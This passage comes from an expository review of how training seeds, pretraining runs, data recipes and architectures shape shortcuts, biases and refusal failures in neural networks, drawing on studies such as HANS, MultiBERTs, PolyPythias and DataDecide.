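| Clause after "or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 0–3% | under 1% |

Guessing would score 50%. Every run failed on the last four kinds, so these failures are systematic across fine-tuning runs that share this pretrained BERT and MNLI. When a passive did support the second sentence, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" supports "The tourists supported the authors", every run scored at least 99%. The failures on passives evidently came from labelling nearly all of them "follows", not from a general difficulty with passives.

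The scores on pairs with swapped subjects and objects vary far too much between runs to be explained by chance on individual pairs. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each kind. If every run had the same independent 19% chance of getting each swapped pair right, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation was 17 points.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to local minima, weight settings from which no small step lowers the loss. Many of these may fit MNLI about equally well, in which case the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this from Juneja and colleagues, who looked for paths between the weights of the 100 networks along which the loss stays low. The networks fell into two groups in separate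 basins of low loss. These groups almost exactly matched the division between networks that did relatively well on the misleading overlap pairs and networks that failed badly. The seed may therefore have led to different kinds of solution, not just stronger or weaker versions of the same rule. Even the best run still got a third of the swapped pairs wrong.

Differences in test error between seeds can come largely from which items are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the actual test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. The seeds in the top 15% on one set of test items were only 0.09 points better than average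 on another. For the larger BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation between runs reflected real differences between the trained models.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the BERT result was a case of underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many networks that score about equally well on new data from the training source. Developers usually treat these networks as equivalent, but the networks may behave very differently on data from other sources.

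D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, where a network must use a misleading cue to get the best score. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. A surgeon's judgement may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse. Structural failures should appear in every network trained in the same way, so if a defect varies between seeds, the training data did not force it.

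If every seed produces the same shortcut, the data may have forced it, but the networks' inductive bias may also be responsible. Shah and colleagues' networks, for instance, relied on a cue that was 95% accurate even though perfectly accurate cues were available.

The clearest example outside language comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains copies of ImageNet's test images with added distortions such as pixelation or simulated snow. On clean images, mean accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The standard deviation was smaller for changes in contrast (0.8 points) and brightness (0.3 points). A network's accuracy on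 clean images barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones, and doing well on one distortion did not predict doing well on another.

Pixelation lowered the networks' scores by 56 points on average, more than 20 times the standard deviation between runs. All the networks had this weakness, and the seed changed only how severe it was.

In a smaller experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the initial weights at that stage. The networks differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of them were similarly calibrated on every familiar camera but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but a statistical test indicated that its size was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

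### Gender bias across pretraining seeds

All 100 of the original BERT runs started from the same pretrained model, so they could not show the effect of repeating the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. HANS accuracy differed between the pretrained models as well as between fine-tuning runs. The F statistic comparing these two sources of variation was 4.95. With 20 runs per model, that implies the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 16% of the variance. Five pretrained models are too few for a precise figure, but most of the variation apparently arose during the short fine-tuning stage.

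They also looked for gender stereotypes. On a task where networks score how similar two sentences are, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They correlated the difference between the two scores with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 fine-tuned networks and was only weakly related to accuracy on the task, so a network could evidently do the task well without relying strongly on the stereotype.

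Five pretraining runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released models from 25 runs, which differ in their initial weights and the order of the training data. The paper uses "artifact" to mean a single trained model, as opposed to the procedure that produced it, so a finding about one artifact may not apply to a model from another run.

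As a case study, they froze each pretrained BERT and trained five small classifiers on top of it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested the classifiers on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations, and measured bias as the correlation between a classifier's gender associations and real employment statistics. Accuracy was steady across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the classifiers, but a large part came from the pretraining seed.

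The same study shows why comparing two single models can mislead. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The mean correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with values for individual treated models ranging from 0.0 to 0.4. Because this range overlaps the original range, someone comparing an untreated model with a treated model from another seed could have concluded that the treatment increased bias. Comparing each model with its own treated version avoided this problem and gave strong evidence of a reduction (p = 0.001).

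Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. These models had a mean correlation of 0.19, apparently a further improvement. To test the difference, the researchers repeatedly resampled both the seeds and the occupations with replacement and recalculated it each time. It was not significant (p = 0.132). When they resampled only the seeds, treating the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, the p-value fell to 0.005, so using many seeds did not make up for testing too few occupations.

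### Language models that generate text

BERT fills in missing words, whereas the models behind chatbots predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated pretraining of next-token models. The team trained five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), with nine new seeds each. The 45 new runs and five existing ones make ten per size. Every run used the Pile, a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens, and produced 154 intermediate versions of the model.

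Most broad measures were stable. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and grammatical categories, named entities and other linguistic information were about equally easy to read from their internal activity. The second kind of test can find the same information in two networks even if they represent it with different features or attention heads.

Their individual answers were less alike. van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure whether pairs of models chose the same options, right or wrong. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two science tests. With four equally popular options, that means two runs choose the same one about 62.5% of the time. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to improve. The paper suggests that all the runs may have started with the same wrong default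 answer. If so, agreement fell because the runs moved away from that answer as they learned.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden jumps in their loss and finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations below the mean for their size. To trace the problem, van der Wal and colleagues calculated summary statistics of the weights at each saved step and used a statistical model to sort the steps into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early and later returned to an earlier one, and they began to follow this path long before their test scores fell. However, the path would not have been a practical early warning, because reliable predictions of final accuracy required about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

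Gender bias again varied between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues interpret the variation differently from Sellam and colleagues. They suspect that it mainly reflects small or poorly designed tests rather than real differences between models. The MultiBERTs result does not settle this, because the two studies used different tests. The PolyPythias runs all shifted abruptly towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender.

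#### How the predictions of different seeds move apart

Counting matching answers discards most of what a language model outputs, which is a probability for every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these full distributions. If two models give a token w the probabilities p(w) and q(w), their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

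KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. It is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model gives them 60% and 40% and the other 50% each, the divergence is about 0.03 bits. If one gives them 90% and 10% and the other the reverse, it is about 2.5 bits.

Fehlauer and colleagues chose this measure because a correlation between predictions can mislead. Two untrained models both give every token nearly the same probability, but their tiny random deviations are unrelated, so the correlation is near zero although the models are almost identical. They averaged the divergence over pairs of PolyPythias seeds and 4,662 positions in held-out text from the Pile, and found four phases:

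1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models become much more alike as they learn how common each token is. Their predictions still largely ignore the preceding text.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use the preceding text and quickly move apart.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again.

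The models' predictions improved throughout, including in the third phase. Two runs can both get closer to the statistics of real text while moving away from each other, if they learn to use context in different ways. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase begins at about the time models learn to use longer contexts, and suggest that the same mechanism may stabilise training. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also stops rising at around step 2,000, and they acknowledge that its gradual increase may have affected the phases.

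Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. These results may slightly understate the advantage of size, because one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used was seed 3, which van der Wal and colleagues identified as an outlier at 410 million parameters.

Agreement also depended on a word's frequency and part of speech. During the third phase, predictions of frequent tokens settled early at a fairly high level of agreement, while predictions of rare ones kept diverging and ended further apart than before training. Function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions converged better than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are usually frequent, but an analysis of both properties together supported both patterns.

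The study does not fully explain this difference. Frequency probably matters because each occurrence of a word contributes to the gradient, so frequent words influence the weights earlier and more often. Grammar may also constrain function words more than nouns. The text before a missing "the" often leaves few alternatives, whereas a missing noun can depend on facts that appear only a few times in the training data, which some runs may learn better than others. The study also found that, by the end of training, the models agreed strongly on tokens that the preceding text made almost certain, which fits this explanation.

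Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the seed still matters in somewhat larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Randomness in the initial weights or data order can change their benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, so a 2% improvement from a new architecture may be luck. These models did no better than guessing on even the simplest two-step reasoning problems, so part of the variation may come from tests that are too hard for them. The overall scores don't show whether the runs relied on different shortcuts.

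### Initial weights, data order and hardware noise

Most of these language-model studies vary the initial weights and data order together, so they don't separate the effects of the two. This is true of the BERT fine-tuning runs, MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, while Allen-Zhu includes a comparison that varies only the initial weights. In PolyPythias, the seed also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The three projects that vary both also don't measure how much hardware noise contributes, which would require repeating a run with its original seed.

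In the earlier experiments on image classifiers, either new initial weights or a tiny change to one weight produced nearly the full variation between runs. This suggests that separating initial weights from data order may matter less than it seems. If language models are as sensitive, keeping the same initial weights would not preserve a run-specific quirk when the data order changes.

Sensitivity to the starting point does not mean that every property of the starting point survives. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied one such property, the overall scale of the random initial weights. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 25 different scales and ten seeds for each. Their measure of memory is

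highest mean test accuracy at any scale − lowest mean test accuracy at any scale.

A value of zero means that the initial scale no longer affects average accuracy.

With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, the scale strongly affected the trained networks. In one setting, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. Under the same conditions, three other optimisers (Adam, AdamW and Muon) reduced the gap to between 4.0 and 4.7 points. Plain gradient descent had a gap of only 0.3 points when it used a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, and no gap with a well-tuned standard recipe.

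Das and colleagues explain this by the accumulated effect of the noise and penalties in training. For plain gradient descent, they propose that forgetting depends on

(1 / batch size) × the sum of (learning rate)² over all steps,

where the batch size is the number of examples used in each step. Going from 300 to 5,000 passes increases this quantity about 17-fold, while a learning rate ten times higher increases it 100-fold. That is consistent with their finding that a higher learning rate helped much more than longer training.

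This result is compatible with strong sensitivity to the seed. A training method can erase the effect of the initial scale while the particular random draw still determines which network results. The measure used by Das and colleagues could not detect the effect of the draw, because it averages over ten seeds at each scale. Their experiments also do not test whether networks lose a particular shortcut.

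A new seed normally draws new initial weights at the same scale. If that scale still affects the network after training, all the runs from one piece of software could share a quirk that looks systematic but disappears when another developer uses a different scale. Repeating the training with more seeds would never reveal that the quirk depends on the scale.

### Systematic on average, run-specific in strength

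The seed studies show that "systematic" and "run-specific" can both apply to one shortcut. Its strength in a particular run can be written as

strength in this run = average over runs + deviation of this run.

A shortcut is systematic across seeds if the average result clearly differs from the null, and its strength is run-specific if the deviations from that average are large compared with measurement noise. For swapped subjects and objects, mean accuracy was 31 points below guessing, so BERT runs on MNLI clearly tended to follow the overlap rule. But the standard deviation was 17 points. Some runs almost always followed the rule, while the most accurate run followed it on only about a third of the pairs. For passives, the mean was 49 points below guessing and the standard deviation was only 1 point, so nearly any run would have given the same result. The gender correlations in MultiBERTs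 resemble the results for swapped subjects and objects. All were positive, but they ranged from weak to strong.

The number of runs a researcher needs therefore depends on the artefact. A single run gives a good estimate for passives. For swapped subjects and objects, estimating the mean to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 45 runs. Rare failures can easily go unseen even in ten runs. If a failure affects one run in 20, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of the ten.

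An average can also hide more than one kind of solution. If the 100 BERT runs fall into two basins, their mean score may not describe a typical network. Reporting the full range of scores, or the share of runs above some level, would avoid this.

### What changing the seed cannot show

An artefact that appears with every seed may come from anything the runs share. The 100 BERT runs that failed on passives shared an architecture, pretrained weights, fine-tuning data, an optimiser and a test, any of which could have caused the failure. Running 900 more seeds would measure the failure more precisely but would not help to distinguish between these causes.

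Variation between seeds does not rule out the data or the architecture as a cause either. If a dataset has few counterexamples to the overlap rule, several solutions can have nearly equal scores, and the seed then affects which one training reaches. The seed makes a difference here because counterexamples are scarce. With more of them, every run might avoid the rule.

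## Experiments that separate the training run from its data

To separate the effect of a training run from that of its data, an experimenter has to vary both. A crossed design does this by testing every combination of the two factors. The comparison of ESIM and DA, with and without the extra HANS-like pairs, was a small example. With two pretrained models, A and B, and two fine-tuning datasets, X and Y, an experimenter fine-tunes each model on each dataset to get AX, AY, BX and BY. AX will resemble AY if an artefact depends only on the pretrained model, and BX if it depends only on the fine-tuning data. The factors may also interact, so that dataset X produces the artefact in model A but not in model B.

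### Swapping instruction data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to look for the source of cognitive biases in language models. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, then asked again after mentioning an arbitrary figure of 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when the answer shifts the way people's answers typically do.

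Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, and the resulting models had opposite biases on some tests. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds for each combination, which made 12 models, and scored them on 32 biases. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

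Two of the biases behaved very differently when the instruction data changed. The scores below are averages over the three seeds. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, and is measured here on valid arguments.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Belief bias | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 |
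| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Belief bias hardly changed with the instruction data but had opposite signs in the two pretrained models. Loss aversion instead varied with the instruction data. It was positive in all six runs trained on Tulu-2 and no higher than 0.01 in any of the six trained on Flan. With 32 biases and so few runs, one pattern this clean could be due to chance, so comparing all the biases together is more informative.

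For that comparison, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well different groupings separated the points. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group, and b its average distance to the models in the other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

The average over all models is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for a grouping that explains little. The researchers calculated it from one score per bias and again from separate scores for the many scenarios in each test. For comparison, they also calculated it for random groups and for the groups that K-means, a standard algorithm, finds without information about how the models were trained.

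| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, separate scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked better than grouping by instruction data in every column, and at least as well as K-means. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That is a fair conclusion from comparing the two factors, but all the silhouette scores are low. Measured with one score per bias, models built on different pretrained models were on average about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%.

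Much of the remaining variation came from the fine-tuning seed. For example, OLMo's status-quo bias after training on Tulu-2 was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds. Averaging over seeds helped, but the correlation between the averages and the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models was still only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The last column comes from six models that other groups fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral on Tulu-2 or another collection, ShareGPT. They fine-tuned all the weights, so the pattern doesn't depend on LoRA. However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the grouping by pretrained model scored best, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

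### Three causes under one name

OLMo, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral are each a single pretrained model with its own architecture and corpus. An effect that this experiment attributes to pretraining could therefore come from the architecture, the data or chance variation in that one run. The experiment can't rule out that pretraining OLMo again on the same corpus would reverse the sign of its belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining models from scratch could have strengthened their claims, but say it was too expensive.

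The same difficulty affects a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies so that developers can train it to give the ones people prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships.

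Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The difference between the two was largest early in training. It narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing. Training on more data narrowed it further, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. An inherited bias can therefore weaken with further training, but how quickly depends on which models are being compared.

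This study also offers some indirect evidence about the role of individual runs. Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of seven Llama models with those of three Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". A preference that arose by accident in one run would be unlikely to recur at every size. But developers sometimes use a larger model to help train a smaller one, so the models within a family may not be independent. The two families also differ in both architecture and corpus.

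### Twenty-five data recipes with three runs each

To distinguish the effects of the run from those of the data, an experimenter needs several runs on each of several corpora. Chang and colleagues found these in DataDecide, a collection of language models that share an architecture. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, trained on 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They then post-trained each base model twice, changing only the seed that set the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

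The team measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful requests, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, using Spearman's correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base model failed on almost exactly the same requests. Pretraining the base model again on the same data lowered the correlation between their failures by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest when the two models shared a base model, lower when their base models were pretrained separately, and lowest when their recipes also differed.

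Runs in this design are nested within recipes, not crossed with them, because a run on one corpus has no real counterpart on another. The design therefore can't separate a run's general effect from an effect specific to that run on that corpus. It can still compare two runs on the same data with two runs on different data, which Itzhak and colleagues could not do.

#### Checking the automatic grader

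An automatic grader labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal, and it made many mistakes. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. Two models from the same base model often give nearly identical replies, so the grader may have made the same errors on both. Spearman's correction does not remove shared errors, so they could have inflated the figure of 0.984.

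Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. On their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a base model than for models that shared only a recipe. The grader's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same replies, so the grader may have exaggerated the effect but did not create it. The hand-labelled figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, and comes from only two base models.

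### How much of the pattern each factor explains

The three averages also allow a rough division of the pattern into parts, although Chang and colleagues do not publish one. Suppose that a model's failure rate on a request is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all 150 models, one from the data recipe, one from the pretraining run, and a remainder that includes the post-training seed. Suppose also that the rates vary across requests by the same amount in every model. The correlation between two models then equals the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common:

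- common to all models = 0.779
- common + recipe = 0.811
- common + recipe + run = 0.984

Subtraction gives the size of each part.

| Source | Calculation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all the models | 0.779 | 77.9% |
| Data recipe | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17.3% |
| Post-training seed and the rest | 1 − 0.984 | 1.6% |

Excluding the common part, the run accounts for about 78% of the remaining variance and the recipe for about 14%. These figures depend on two assumptions: that the rates vary by the same amount in every model, and that a recipe has the same effect in every run. If either is wrong, the variance won't divide so neatly into separate parts.

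The common part is by far the largest, and it has several possible sources. All 150 models share an architecture and post-training data, and some requests are easier to refuse than others, just as some ImageNet photographs are easier to classify. Any grading errors that affect all the models alike would also contribute, as would anything the models learn from all 25 corpora. The 3.2% for the recipe therefore measures only how much the differences between these 25 recipes mattered, not the total influence of the pretraining data. A corpus unlike any of them might have a much larger effect.

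The post-training data apparently do not explain the effect of the run. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public data, the advantage of sharing a base model was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original examples. They also repeated the comparison with smaller models on one recipe, and the advantage was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. All the models belong to one family, and even the largest are much smaller than commercial chatbots, so the size of the effect in commercial chatbots is unknown.

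### Running the same seed again

Two models from the same base model share both its pretraining seed and its pretraining run. To find out which makes them alike, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. They then post-trained the new base models in the usual way.

Models from different runs of this one seed had an average correlation of 0.844. On the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Sharing the seed therefore raised the correlation only about a sixth as much as sharing the run did, so most of what the models inherit is specific to the run.

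In a short test with three runs from the same seed, nearly every group of weights differed after the first training step, though only by a few parts in a million. By the end of pretraining, the weights of both full reruns were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed would be. Rounding differences were apparently enough to cause this, as they are in image classifiers.

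Even the small advantage of sharing a seed is uncertain. It is based on three runs from one seed and three runs with different seeds, and the published intervals account for variation between requests but not between runs. On harmless requests, models from the first rerun resembled the original run's models less (0.793) than models with different seeds resembled each other (0.851).

#### Initial weights crossed with data order

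Chang and colleagues also tested initial weights and data order separately with two partial reruns, each combining the initial weights of one released run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.823 between models that shared neither factor and 0.822 between models that shared only one. Neither factor alone had a detectable effect on where the models failed.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for the overall loss of a 300-million-parameter language model. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two factors contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to rule that out, but the results agree with the much larger experiments on image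 classifiers. In the comparison by Allen-Zhu that changed only the initial weights, benchmark scores still varied substantially.

Yang and Park (2026) crossed the two factors most fully, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained small language models on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, identified only by code numbers. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Across 278 pretraining seeds, the best accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had nearly the same pretraining loss.

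Yang and Park took ten of these runs and combined their initial weights with one another's data orders. The initial weights from successful runs did not reliably do well with other data orders, nor did the data orders from successful runs reliably do well with other initial weights. Success depended on the combination, which is an interaction in the sense of a crossed design. This explains how a run can have a strong and lasting character although neither its initial weights nor its data order has one alone.

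Yang and Park also investigated where that character is stored. They continued pretraining two poor models while pulling the internal activity in one layer towards that of an exceptionally good model, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from the level of the failing runs to 27% and 28%. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7%. The models' ordinary predictions were already similar, so the important difference was in how each run represented the cities internally. The same intervention helped in two sizes of Pythia, but most of the evidence comes from this artificial world.

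### How often a model fails and where it fails

The data recipe had little effect on which requests a model failed to refuse, but a large effect on how often it failed overall. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average failure rate and divided the variance of these averages among the three factors.

| Factor | Share of variance in how often models fail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
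| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on a model's overall failure rate. If a recipe made a model fail 5 percentage points more often on every request, its average failure rate would rise by 5 points but its correlation with other models would not change. A run can make a model weaker on some requests and stronger on others, and these differences largely cancel out in an average over 3,212 requests. The percentages here also describe variation between the averages of whole models, whereas the earlier division concerned variation from request to request.

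The intervals are wide, so the recipe may not matter more than the base model even for the average. Together, the base model and the post-training seed account for about half of the variance. Anyone who compares two corpora by training one model on each could therefore easily mistake a chance result of one run for an effect of the data.

The distinction applies to other artefacts. Two networks said to "share a weakness" may fail equally often or fail on the same inputs, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In these models, how often a network fails depends more on the corpus, while which inputs it fails on depends more on the particular training run.

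### When later training matters more

Fine-tuning sometimes matters more than the pretraining run. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiment, most of the variation in performance on HANS arose during fine-tuning. Yang and Park found the opposite when they fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Models that were clearly good or bad at the new task remained so whatever the fine-tuning seed, and only those near the boundary between good and bad were sensitive to it.

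That exception may help reconcile the two results. If pretraining leaves a model strongly inclined towards one solution, a different fine-tuning seed will rarely change the outcome. BERT may instead have been almost equally inclined towards the overlap rule and better rules, so the fine-tuning seed could determine which it learned. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Fine-tuning data can also override the pretrained model. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) crossed several pretrained models with many datasets for judging whether Bengali text is positive or negative. Some datasets produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever pretrained model was used. For example, one always produced a bias towards Bangladeshis and another towards Indians. But a third dataset produced a bias towards Indians in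 mBERT, a multilingual model, and towards Bangladeshis in BanglaBERT. Such a bias comes from an interaction between the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data and can't be attributed to either alone, because changing either one can reverse it.

The data can matter within a single pretraining run, too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one run into branches and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety-related text. All the branches then received the same two stages of post-training, first on sample answers and then on preferences between answers. A branch could end up refusing more often either because it refused more after the first stage or because it lost less of that behaviour in the second, so the researchers measured the loss. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches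 refused similarly after the first stage but differently after the second.

Models with a shared ancestor thus do not necessarily behave the same way, and two models that look alike at one stage may respond differently to the same further training. To attribute such a difference to the final data, an experimenter would also have to repeat each branch on the same source with a different data order. Reruns diverge from their first step, so branches trained on identical text might diverge too.

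## Experiments that change the architecture

All 150 models that Chang and colleagues compared had the same architecture, which may explain part of the large overlap in where they failed. Testing this requires changing the architecture while keeping the data the same. This is harder than changing the seed, because developers usually choose new training settings for a new architecture. In their review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues write that architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together determine which solutions a network finds easy. Many comparisons of architectures change more than one of these factors.

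### Whether different vision networks fail on the same images

In the study that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with people who had classified the same pictures. Most of the pictures had been altered into outline drawings, black silhouettes, or images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds, the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

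Networks from the same family agreed most on average, but agreement between families was also high. The highest error consistency, 0.793 on outline drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. That figure is probably a little inflated, since it is the highest of 120 pairs and comes from only 160 pictures. A more reliable figure, from 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, is the 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system. The average on those pictures was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

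If the pictures that networks got wrong were hard for any observer, networks and people would have agreed much more. The networks therefore seem to share a difficulty of their own. But they share both the ImageNet data and the use of convolution, so we can't tell from this comparison which is responsible.

Vision transformers can be used to test the role of convolution. They cut a picture into patches and use attention, an operation that lets each patch draw information from any other. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that a vision transformer made errors more consistent with people's than convolutional networks did, so changing the architecture had some effect.

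The two designs also look similar in how concentrated their errors are. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) examines which wrong answers networks give, which error consistency doesn't measure. For each class, it calculates an effective number of wrong answers, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the errors. This number is 10 if the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong classes, and lower if they are concentrated on fewer. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, errors were concentrated in a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-B/16) and a modernised convolutional network (ConvNeXt-V2). Two networks could have equally concentrated errors and still confuse quite different classes.

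### Texture bias

The pictures with conflicting shape and texture come from an earlier study by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. One of them shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. Four networks all went by texture more often than shape. ResNet-50 went by shape 22% of the time, VGG-16 17%, GoogLeNet 31% and AlexNet 43%.

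The same study showed that convolution does not force this preference. ResNet-50 classified images by shape 81% of the time after training on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. Since the architecture had not changed, the preference must have depended partly on the useful textures in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

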